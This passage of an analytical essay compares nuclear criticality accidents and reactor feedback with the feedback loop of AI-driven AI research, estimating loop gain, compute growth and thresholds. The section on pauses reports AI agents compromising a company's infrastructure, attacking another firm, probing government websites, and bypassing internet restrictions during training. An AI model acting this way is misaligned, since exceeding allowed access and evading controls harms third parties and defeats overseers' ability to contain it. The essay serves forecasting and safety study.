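*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), an official Los Alamos report, describes a 1954 accident at Oak Ridge in which the reaction was faster than the assembly. A neutron-absorbing part came loose inside an experimental tank and tipped over, which raised k. The part took 0.91 seconds to reach its final position. The burst of power came about 0.07 seconds after the tank became prompt critical, while the part was still falling.

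### The Los Alamos accident of August 1945

On 21 August 1945 an experimenter at Los Alamos was stacking bricks by hand around a core of fissile metal. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the core, so each one raised k. As he moved the last brick over the stack, the neutron counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He began to pull his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the stack, taking it past prompt critical. He pushed the brick off and took the stack apart, but he had already received a fatal dose and died 28 days later. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* names him as Harry Daghlian.

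Daghlian's slow approach had given him a correct warning, but it didn't save him because the last brick fell faster than he could react and added more reactivity than the assembly still needed to become critical. Nine months later, another component slipped while Louis Slotin was giving a demonstration with the same core. Slotin died nine days after the accident, although McLaughlin and colleagues think he separated the parts in perhaps less than half a second.

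Approaching criticality in steps can also be too sudden. At Hanford in 1951, operators withdrawing a safety rod by remote control left too little time between steps. The assembly went supercritical, but nobody was hurt.

Los Alamos responded to the hand-assembly accidents by moving people away from the experiments. It chose an isolated canyon for the work in 1946 and later operated the assemblies remotely (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2017). Several more accidental bursts followed, but the operators were a quarter of a mile away and were unharmed.

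### New computing power

The most obvious counterpart of a falling brick is a large block of computing power that starts running all at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year, or a doubling every six months. Spending has grown at a similar pace, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

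These averages can hide sudden jumps, because a company can rent a data centre that someone else has already built. According to Clawdbytes, an automated digest of Epoch AI's work and so a weak source, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That would have been more than three-quarters of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024. But for a company that already has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it's an 18 per cent increase, or about six weeks of growth at a fourfold yearly rate.

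Steps like this are possible because the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they may use a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can make chips, and there would be fewer large blocks of computing power left to rent.

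A company can also redirect chips it already has to research. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. Moving all of it to research would have doubled OpenAI's research capacity, but the company would have lost most of its revenue.

### A restart after a pause

Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how fast a company can redirect computing power. On 20 July, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, a new model with possibly critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per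 cent over the following week. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of that fall.

The chips therefore stayed in use, and lifting the restrictions would mostly have moved computing power back from other models. Any sudden increase would also have been small after such a short pause. A company whose computing power grows fourfold a year adds only about 5 per cent in two weeks, but doubles it in six months.

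The step could be much larger if a company kept training better models but barred its researchers from using them, then lifted the ban. All the ability gained in the meantime would enter the research loop at once. Christiano describes a similar case, in which people refuse to use AI in AI research and then change their minds.

### A new model across a laboratory

A company's researchers can start using a new model before the public hears of it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released on 9 July, reports that researchers were already using the model during internal testing. Each active researcher was generating more than twice as much text per day with AI as at the peak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The announcement doesn't give the time between training and this use, but it was probably a matter of weeks, since GPT-5.5 had come out only eleven weeks before GPT-5.6.

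By contrast, training a new model can take three months or more. A model therefore spreads through a laboratory much faster than the laboratory can make its successor, so research capacity may rise in steps, one for each model.

A new model is the closest match to Daghlian's brick of the three candidates, because a better model may take over new tasks, which raises a and therefore k. More chips mainly let a company do more of the research that AI can already do.

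### The hundredfold rise in coding inference

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding inference (running finished models to write and test code) had grown 100-fold in six months. The share doubled about every four weeks, and at that pace it would grow tenfold during a three-month training run.

| What grew at OpenAI | Growth | Period | Doubling time |
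|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 4-fold | 1 year | 6 months |
| Coding inference's share of research computing power | 100-fold | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| Median use of the coding agent Codex in the research department | 56-fold | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| Agents' working time per hour of human research labour | from less than 1 hour to 3.1 hours | about 2.5 months | less than 7 weeks |

The Codex figure comes from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* and the last row from OpenAI's report on research acceleration. Growth was also uneven within these periods. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed at about $150 to $165 into July 2026, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August.

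The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for coding inference may be less dramatic than it sounds. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this one must have started at 1 per cent or less. If it is now 10 per cent, it was 0.1 per cent six months earlier. It can't rise 100-fold again unless it is still 1 per cent or less.

OpenAI also reported that its internal use of agents rose only about 22-fold over the same period, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Either each token now takes more computing power or the two counts cover different work. OpenAI cautioned that such figures don't measure research progress. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* still states that no model in the family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The Next Web, reporting on a related OpenAI paper about Codex, pointed out that all the paper's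 statistics came from a company with a financial interest in promoting the product.

### Level of effort and loop gain

The main objection to treating such steps as sudden assembly is that extra research effort does not necessarily increase feedback. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, a single large increase in effort speeds up progress at first, but the effect fades as ideas get harder to find.

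The table shows the difference, using the equation for partly automated research with λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, a = 0.4 and outside inputs growing at 0.3 a year. In the first case, the computing power that runs AI researchers suddenly doubles, then keeps growing as before. In the second, a jumps from 0.4 to 0.7, which raises k from 0.6 to 1.05.

| Time after the step | Growth rate of A if computing power doubles (before the step = 1) | Growth rate of A if k jumps to 1.05 (before the step = 1) |
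|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 3 years | 1.10 | 1.89 |
| 5 years | 1.07 | 3.01 |

For the first eight months, the step that leaves k unchanged has the larger effect, so an observer judging by early results would worry about the wrong step. The calculation simplifies the second case, because AI systems that took over new tasks would probably also add some research effort immediately.

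The objection holds for a block of chips but not for the hundredfold rise, which is a change in how OpenAI divides its computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the response of research effort to AI capability as γS, where S is inference's share of all research spending and γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies of the same AI. The loop gain rises in proportion to S.

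Given their estimates for the other quantities, the loop gain is between one and two times S. An S of 1 per cent gives a loop gain of 0.01 to 0.02, and an S of 10 per cent gives 0.1 to 0.2. Even at two times S, inference would have to take about half of all research spending before the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues know of no data on S, but think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

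These figures may be too low. The formula assumes companies already divide their budgets in the best way, but a company whose use of AI doubles every four weeks is probably still adjusting. If it is using too little inference, an extra 1 per cent of inference would help more than S implies. The estimates of γ also rely on research from 2023, before coding agents were widely used.

### Warning inside and outside the company

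Sudden steps in AI research are less accidental than the falling brick. Companies plan them, pay for them and know when they will happen, so they could measure a new model's effect on a few research teams before giving it to the rest. Daghlian could tell from his counters what the last brick would do, but AI companies have no established instrument for measuring loop gain, so they can know when a step will happen without knowing its effect on k.

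People outside the companies learn of these increases later. OpenAI published the hundredfold figure at the end of the six months it covered. In its research organization, agents' total working time overtook people's in June at the earliest, and the company reported this in September. If such an increase had pushed the loop past the threshold, the public might have learned of it only afterward.

How much a late warning matters depends on how fast progress accelerates after the threshold is crossed. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, where AI does all the research, the speed of progress would double in about eight months and double again in another four. Measured changes in how OpenAI uses AI are faster than that, so a loop with these growth times could cross the threshold with little visible acceleration beforehand. Its managers would still have months to notice the acceleration and respond,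 while Slotin had less than half a second. They would have less time if quick improvements to existing models could sustain the loop without waiting for new training runs.

Weapon designers have to cross the critical threshold quickly because a reaction that starts too soon drives the material apart. In AI, a research loop that starts to work early helps a company add capacity by producing better tools and more revenue. Companies may hurry for commercial reasons, but the feedback itself doesn't prevent them from approaching the threshold slowly.

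## Feedback that slows or stops a chain reaction

In the growth formula for a supercritical pile, k stays constant and the neutrons multiply forever. Real chain reactions end, often because the heat they release lowers k. This is called negative feedback, the opposite of the steam feedback at Chernobyl, where extra power raised k.

### How heat lowers k

Most of the uranium in a typical reactor is uranium-238, which usually absorbs a neutron without splitting. It absorbs neutrons most readily within certain narrow bands of neutron energy. When the fuel heats up, its atoms vibrate faster and the Doppler effect widens these bands, so uranium-238 captures more neutrons and leaves fewer to cause fission.

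Heat also thins the moderator, the material that slows neutrons to speeds at which they split uranium-235 more easily. In many reactors the moderator is water, which becomes less dense as it heats and far less dense when it boils, so fewer neutrons slow down and k falls. But in a reactor with more water than the amount that maximizes k, thinning the water raises k at first.

The two effects also differ in speed. The Doppler effect begins as soon as the fuel gets hotter, while the water's effect begins only after heat has moved out of the fuel. Only the Doppler effect acts soon enough to slow a very fast reaction.

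### A pulse in a TRIGA reactor

The TRIGA is a small research reactor whose designers relied on immediate feedback. Simnad, Foushee and West (1976) explain that the designers looked for a fuel that would stop a surge by heating up, even if someone suddenly added all the reactivity available. Operators can therefore make a TRIGA prompt critical on purpose. They start with the reactor critical at perhaps 100 watts, then use compressed air to shoot a control rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second.

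The IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, a training text for operators, includes a record of one such pulse. The rod added 1.4 per cent of reactivity, about twice the delayed neutrons' share. Power reached 523 megawatts, about 2,000 times the usual operating power of a small TRIGA, and stayed above half that level for only 22 milliseconds. The fuel peaked at 259°C. The whole pulse released 12.6 megajoules, enough to heat about 37 litres of water to boiling.

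The Doppler effect supplies only 15 to 20 per cent of the feedback in standard TRIGA fuel. Most of the rest comes from hydrogen mixed into the fuel as a moderator. Hot hydrogen atoms pass energy to slow neutrons, which makes the neutrons more likely to leave the fuel before they split a uranium nucleus. The hydrogen and uranium heat up together because they are in the same solid.

The simplest model of a pulse ignores delayed neutrons and the loss of heat from the fuel, since both are too slow to matter. Let ρ be the reactivity beyond prompt critical once the rod is out, E the energy released so far, and b the reactivity that each unit of energy removes. With a generation time of ℓ, power P changes at the rate

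dP/dt = (ρ − bE)P/ℓ

Since P is the rate at which E rises, dividing both sides by P gives the change in power per unit of energy:

dP/dE = (ρ − bE)/ℓ

If the power starts close to zero, this adds up to

P = (ρE − bE²/2)/ℓ

Power peaks when E = ρ/b, by which point the heat has removed all the reactivity beyond prompt critical. The reaction keeps heating the fuel as it dies away, and power returns to zero when E = 2ρ/b. The pulse therefore releases twice the energy needed to cancel the excess reactivity.

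This model fits the recorded pulse well. Given the peak power and the initial growth rate, it predicts a release of 13.4 megajoules, about 6 per cent more than the instruments measured.

The overshoot leaves the reactor as far below prompt critical as it started above. After an insertion of reactivity more than twice the delayed neutrons' share, the reactor stays subcritical until it cools. Ravnik (2026) explains in *Reactor Physics of Pulsing* that the power would then rise again, so the safety system shuts the reactor down about five seconds after the pulse. The pulse itself ends within a second, without any action by the control rods.

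### Self-limiting but violent

According to the model, doubling the excess reactivity doubles the energy released and quadruples the peak power. A TRIGA can safely take repeated reactivity insertions of four times the delayed neutrons' share. Reactors with aluminium-uranium fuel plates that were tested in Idaho also had negative feedback, but an insertion of 2.4 times that share damaged the fuel, and one of 3.6 times violently destroyed the core. Even a TRIGA's feedback has a limit, according to a safety analysis available from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, because a larger insertion makes the fuel hotter before the pulse ends.

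In this model, the generation time affects how fast a reaction runs but not the total energy it releases. For example, one type of TRIGA fuel has a generation time about half as long as the standard type. With the same excess and feedback, its pulses are about twice as high and half as long, but they heat the fuel by the same amount.

### The natural reactors at Oklo

Negative feedback can also switch a reaction on and off for a very long time. About two billion years ago, at Oklo in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeped into rich uranium deposits and acted as a moderator. Uranium-235 made up nearly 4 per cent of natural uranium then, enough for a chain reaction, compared with less than 1 per cent today. The reaction boiled the water away, and without a moderator k fell below 1. When the rock cooled, water returned and the reaction restarted.

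Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva (2004), in *Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor in the Oklo/Okelobondo Area in Gabon*, worked out the timing of the reactor's cycles from xenon trapped in minerals at the site. Fission produces several isotopes of xenon, some sooner than others, and the minerals trapped the gas only after they had cooled. The proportions of these isotopes imply that the reactor repeatedly ran for about 30 minutes and then stopped for about two and a half hours. It could stop for good only after a permanent change, such as the loss of its uranium-235.

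### A falling return to research

In the standard research equation, ideas get harder to find as algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. But if β is constant, r does not fall as A rises. If r starts at 1.5, it is still 1.5 after a million-fold improvement, and nothing in the equation ends the acceleration. Research would produce a pulse like a TRIGA's only if r fell as software improved.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, λ is 0.6, and A doubles every month at first. Suppose also that β rises by the same amount with each doubling of A, from 0.4 at the start to 0.6 once A has improved 10,000-fold. A reaches that level after about seven and a half months. By then r has fallen from 1.5 to 1, and the acceleration ends with A doubling 2.5 times as fast as it did at first.

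The growth rate takes just as long to fall back to its starting value. In those further seven and a half months, A improves by another factor of 10,000, which brings the total improvement to a factor of 100 million. This is the same factor of two as in the reactor, but on a logarithmic scale. When r falls below 1, the growth rate stops rising, but four of the eight tenfold improvements are still to come before it even returns to its starting value.

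Nobody has measured how fast r falls in AI research. Most existing estimates of r use an average rate of progress over several years, which can't show whether r was falling during that time, so they are of little use for predicting when an explosion would end.

### Shortages of chips and data

A shortage of computing power could slow progress much more. On one of Whitfill and Wu's two readings of the evidence, it would rule out an explosion from software alone, and on the other it would do little to prevent one. Companies can relieve the shortage by building data centres, though, so research that stalled for lack of chips might speed up again whenever a new one opened, just as the reaction at Oklo restarted when water returned. Such a stall might last months or years, and it would be little guide to where progress would finally stop.

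The evidence that a shortage of training data will limit progress varies by field. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies already rely less on such text, because an AI system can attempt a problem, check the result and learn from it. AI research has the same advantage, since a system can often test quickly whether a change makes training more efficient. In biology and other fields that need slow or expensive real-world experiments, a shortage of data may hold progress back for longer, which is one way broad ability could fall behind narrow research skill.

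### Ord's four phases

A minimum generation time limits the growth rate of A rather than its level. Once trips round the loop can't get any shorter, A grows exponentially if each trip improves it by the same percentage. Ord considers such a minimum particularly likely. He combines it with a ceiling on A to describe an explosion in four phases. Progress is exponential at human speed, accelerates as automation shortens the trips, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and then levels off.

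The table below illustrates these phases with invented numbers. Each trip raises A by 50 per cent. Trips take six months at first, then each one is 10 per cent shorter than the last until they take one month. The ceiling is a million times the level of A when the acceleration starts.

| Phase | Length of a trip | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | 6 months | 2.25-fold a year |
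| Acceleration | falls from 6 months to 1 | about 1,000-fold in 50 months |
| Machine-speed exponential | 1 month | about 130-fold a year, for roughly a year |
| Plateau | 1 month | slows to a stop at the ceiling |

If the trips had kept getting shorter, A would have reached infinity ten months after the second phase ended. With the one-month minimum, A grows about 58-fold in those ten months.

For the last phase, Ord suggests the logistic equation, which describes many populations that run out of room:

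dA/dt = gA(1 − A/M)

Here M is the ceiling and g is the growth rate without one. When A is at 1 per cent of M, it grows only 1 per cent more slowly than it would without a ceiling, and at 10 per cent of M it grows 10 per cent more slowly. In the example, A then passes half of M within six months. Steady exponential growth is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Lower ceilings could come from the available energy and matter, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or gaps in the training data. An explosion might also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it, or because the systems became too large and complicated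 to improve. Explosions could therefore end at very different levels of intelligence, and an AI system that had stopped improving might be far from perfect.

The phases are less certain than they look in the table. Ord assumes that each trip improves A by a constant factor, but he regards other patterns as possible. If the gain per trip rose while the trips stayed the same length, progress would still accelerate in the third phase. If the gain shrank fast enough, progress might level off before the trips reached their minimum length.

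### How large a software explosion might be

In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how fast software could improve and how far. They simulated a company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed, and r falls to zero as software approaches its limits. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn from the ranges below, treating every doubling within a range as equally likely.

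| Assumption | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when full automation begins | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, r, at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before the limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | about 10 |

They concluded that such an explosion would probably (about 60 per cent) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and they gave it about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined. They attribute half of that gain to each.

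The 60 per cent figure depends less on feedback than it might seem. Three years' worth of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. A company that started at the median speed-up of eight would make that much progress in nine months, even if it never accelerated. The ceiling hardly affects this result either, because even the lowest ceiling in the range allows more than three years' worth of progress.

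The 20 per cent figure depends much more on both feedback and the ceiling. Ten years of total progress requires software to advance an average of 20 times as fast as before over the year, and only about one simulation in six starts at that speed. If recent progress has been worth about a factor of ten a year, roughly half of the simulations also hit their ceiling before reaching ten years' worth of progress.

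The range for the ceiling is therefore important, but it is also the weakest part of the estimate. The researchers asked people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its two authors accepted that the true uncertainty was far wider than their range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also include lower ceilings, since nobody has shown that software could improve a million-fold after full automation.

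### What remains after the pulse

After a pulse, a TRIGA reactor's power falls almost to zero, and its fuel cools in about 15 minutes. The growth rate of A can also fall, but A itself is more like heat that never leaves the fuel. An intelligence explosion that ended after a year would still leave the world with everything it had produced.

The heat can also damage the reactor, so engineers limit a pulse by fuel temperature rather than by power. The same reasoning suggests that the level at which an intelligence explosion stops may matter as much as its speed. A slower explosion gives people more time to prepare, but if it stops at the same level, they eventually face equally capable systems.

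Engineers also knew how strong the TRIGA's feedback was before anyone relied on it. Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959) tested an early version with sudden reactivity insertions of up to 1.6 per cent and found that the rising fuel temperature, rather than boiling water, did most to limit the power. When the manufacturer later introduced a fuel that responded differently to heat, it made extensive calculations and tested the fuel in a reactor. The feedback that slows AI research is a side effect that nobody designed, and each new model or method may change it before anyone has measured it.

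### Pauses as control rods

Limits on ideas, chips and intelligence would slow AI research whether or not anyone wanted them to. Control rods correspond to deliberate decisions, such as a company stopping a training run or keeping its researchers from using a model. The company can reverse these decisions later. A TRIGA pulse happens far too quickly for people to intervene, but a research loop that takes weeks or months leaves them time to act.

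OpenAI and Anthropic both made decisions of this kind in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

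OpenAI went further in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It has also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

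The September pause acts on the research loop more directly than halting training alone would. Stopping a training run delays the next model, but existing AI systems can keep doing research. They need tools to write code and run experiments, so banning the use of the best models with tools immediately reduces AI's contribution to research. Less capable models can still take over some of the work, just as other models took over most of the computing power in August.

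These companies paused because agents had broken rules or escaped restrictions, not because anyone had measured an acceleration. A well-behaved research loop could therefore pass its threshold without giving anyone this kind of reason to stop it. OpenAI also took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack. A week is short compared with a training run, but long if further training can improve existing models within days.

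Each company can also slow only its own AI development, as if several operators shared a reactor and each controlled only some of the rods. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that this was necessary. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

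## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about the approach to a threshold

The claim that little happens below the threshold concerns only the progress that AI itself drives. AI progress was rapid in 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't refute the claim, because companies were quickly adding people and chips, and those additions alone would have brought rapid progress.

An inverse-count plot for AI research would therefore need two numbers at each of several dates: how fast algorithms improve, and how fast they would improve if better AI gave researchers no extra help. Nobody can observe the second number, so researchers have to infer it from how much more work people get done when their AI tools get better.

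### The 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of this kind in September 2026. Their loop gain is the product of three quantities: the returns to research effort, the response of capability to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to capability.

One estimate of the returns to research effort, r, divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works if both rates are steady. The estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and computing power for experiments also roughly triple, so r is about 1.

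The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points on the index, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5.

The loop then sustains itself if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

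The observed productivity gain is about 9 per cent per index point, compounded. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this fourfold gain with the 16-point rise in the index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, alongside the coding agent Claude Code, studies had not established that AI helped programmers at all.

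This converts to a loop gain of (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5, or about 0.56. Because Cunningham and colleagues have already allowed for ideas getting harder to find, this is the same quantity as k = ra. If growth had time to settle at this loop gain, the formula for subcritical multiplication, 1/(1 − k), implies that algorithms would improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the feedback.

### How much the inputs could change the result

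The table changes one input at a time, using alternative values from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The loop gains are calculated with the same arithmetic.

| Change | Loop gain | Amplification once growth settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| AI makes engineers 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| AI makes engineers 1.4 times as productive | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 | 1.2 |
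| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, not threefold | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 | no steady level |

The fourfold gain is probably the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, which also needs computing power for experiments. The loop gain should include only the effect of better AI with computing power held fixed, but some of the fourfold gain must have come from running far more AI, since the share of OpenAI's research computing power used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

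These errors all make the loop look stronger than it is. The estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency, however, could be too high or too low. The two low figures in the table come from Gundlach and colleagues, who found slower progress in small training runs than in large ones. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers every stage of building a model. If it is correct, the loop would be above its threshold.

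But the tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. At 4.5 points per doubling, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add 15 points to the index each year. If training computing power is still growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, it would add another 9 or 10. The index has recently risen by only 14 or 15 points a year in total. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but there is too little data on the training computing power of models released since 2024 to tell which.

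Another problem with the estimate of r is that it assumes steady growth, while AI companies' use of AI in research has lately grown far too fast to count as steady. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending it accounts for.

### A plot with two readings

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, during which AI's contribution was probably rising. This matters a lot for plotting 1 − k against the capabilities index. In February 2025, 1 − k was close to 1, and over the next 16 points of the index it averaged 0.44.

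If the average of 0.44 also holds at the end of the period, a straight line from the first reading reaches zero, the threshold, about 12 index points later, or in ten months at the index's recent pace. If k instead rose steadily from zero, the average describes the middle of the period, so k was about 1.13 by the end and the loop had passed its threshold before Opus 4.8 came out. Both estimates assume a fourfold gain in productivity. With a twofold gain, the threshold is nearly three years away under the first assumption and ten months away under the second.

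Nobody can draw a useful inverse-count plot for AI research yet. The calibration provides only a starting point and one average, whereas Fermi had a new reading every day and a theory for choosing what to plot. A feedback loop that strengthens itself could also cross the threshold after only a modest rise in growth, and extrapolating a straight line would then predict the crossing too late.

Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is becoming more responsive to capability. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was below its threshold over the period they studied but could pass it soon. Chan and colleagues likewise write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are likely approaching it. They cite an earlier version of the same calibration, so this is not a second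 estimate.

### The capabilities index and Anthropic's automation figures

A self-driven acceleration should eventually show up in the capabilities index. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. That change came too early for coding agents to explain it, because Claude Code appeared ten months later. The pace has been steady since then, and Epoch AI's more recent figure is 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise slightly faster than the trend but close to it.

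The index is a crude measure of algorithmic progress because it also responds to training computing power. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency accounts for about 7 of the 15 points the index gains each year. If algorithms began to improve twice as fast, the index would rise by about 22 points a year, and a year of data would probably reveal the change. If they improved a quarter faster, the index would gain fewer than two extra points a year, which would be harder to detect. Slower growth in training computing power could hide an even larger speedup.

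Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation: the share of its AI research and development that Claude does with only high-level human supervision. This share rose from 1 per cent or less in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work that AI leads rose from 1 to 26 per cent within months, but this share is not a measure of k. If Claude finished 26 per cent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a fourfold gain, AI would have to remove three-quarters of the time that research takes. If the engineers' estimate is roughly right, most of the gain must come from work that people still lead with AI's help. The work that is not yet automated may also be the hardest to hand over to AI.

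Some evidence is available about that harder work. Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. However, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

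A system card (a safety report on a model) that Anthropic published in September 2026 found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress due to AI. This is good evidence that an explosion was not already far advanced at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of how far away the threshold was. In the research equation with λ and β both at 0.6 and outside inputs that triple every year, if the loop gain jumped from 0 to 0.56, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast after one year. If it jumped to 1, the threshold, they would improve 1.9 times as fast, which is still less than double. With λ and β both at 1, the jump to the threshold would make them improve 3 times as fast, which the test would detect. The calculation leaves out any immediate boost from handing tasks to AI.

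In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam took a sceptical view of the same evidence, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Flat results count against the claim that an explosion is under way, but a subcritical loop with a rising k could also produce them, because people may use AI for more and more of the easier work while its success on the hardest tasks barely changes.

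### Measures that can run away by themselves

METR's time horizon seems to show the acceleration that the capabilities index lacks. Chan and colleagues note that it doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. Extrapolating the recent trend, they project that AI systems will be able to complete AI research projects of several months by mid-2028.

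Ord cautions that measures like the time horizon can rise sharply without any dramatic change in the system. The time horizon resembles the mean time between failures, which engineers use for machines. If a system fails on 4 per cent of its tasks one month, then on 3, 2, 1 and 0 per cent in the months that follow, the average number of tasks it completes per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, even though the failure rate falls by the same amount every month.

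Ord writes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that AI did the kinds of task in METR's tests perfectly, however long they took. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. An accelerating time horizon is therefore weak evidence that the research loop is getting stronger.

### Why a finite record cannot settle the question

Suppose a company measured everything correctly and found that its algorithms improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the level of the algorithms, A, would grow as exp(0.05t²), where t is the time in months. A would be about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and would never become infinite. An observer who relied on the standard research equation would instead expect singular growth, in which A becomes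 infinite in a finite time.

Ord concludes that returns over a finite period cannot show whether growth will be singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. That depends on how A grows as it rises without limit. For example, growth at a suitable multiple of A^1.18 is singular, but growth at the rate A log A is not. The two rates stay within about 2 per cent of each other while A rises from 100 to 1,000, so no realistic data on AI could distinguish them over that range.

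In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a famous forecast of this kind. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which is next month. The curve described the past well, but population growth slowed soon after the forecast.

This limit is tolerable for forecasters concerned only with the next few years. Their more pressing difficulty is that progress is irregular, so they need time to distinguish a real acceleration from a run of luck.

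### An explosion date with a spread

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this difficulty by adding chance to the research equation. In its model, AI does all the research, and progress comes in separate ideas that arrive after random waits, each multiplying A by the same factor. As A rises, ideas arrive more often, at an average rate proportional to A^(λ − β).

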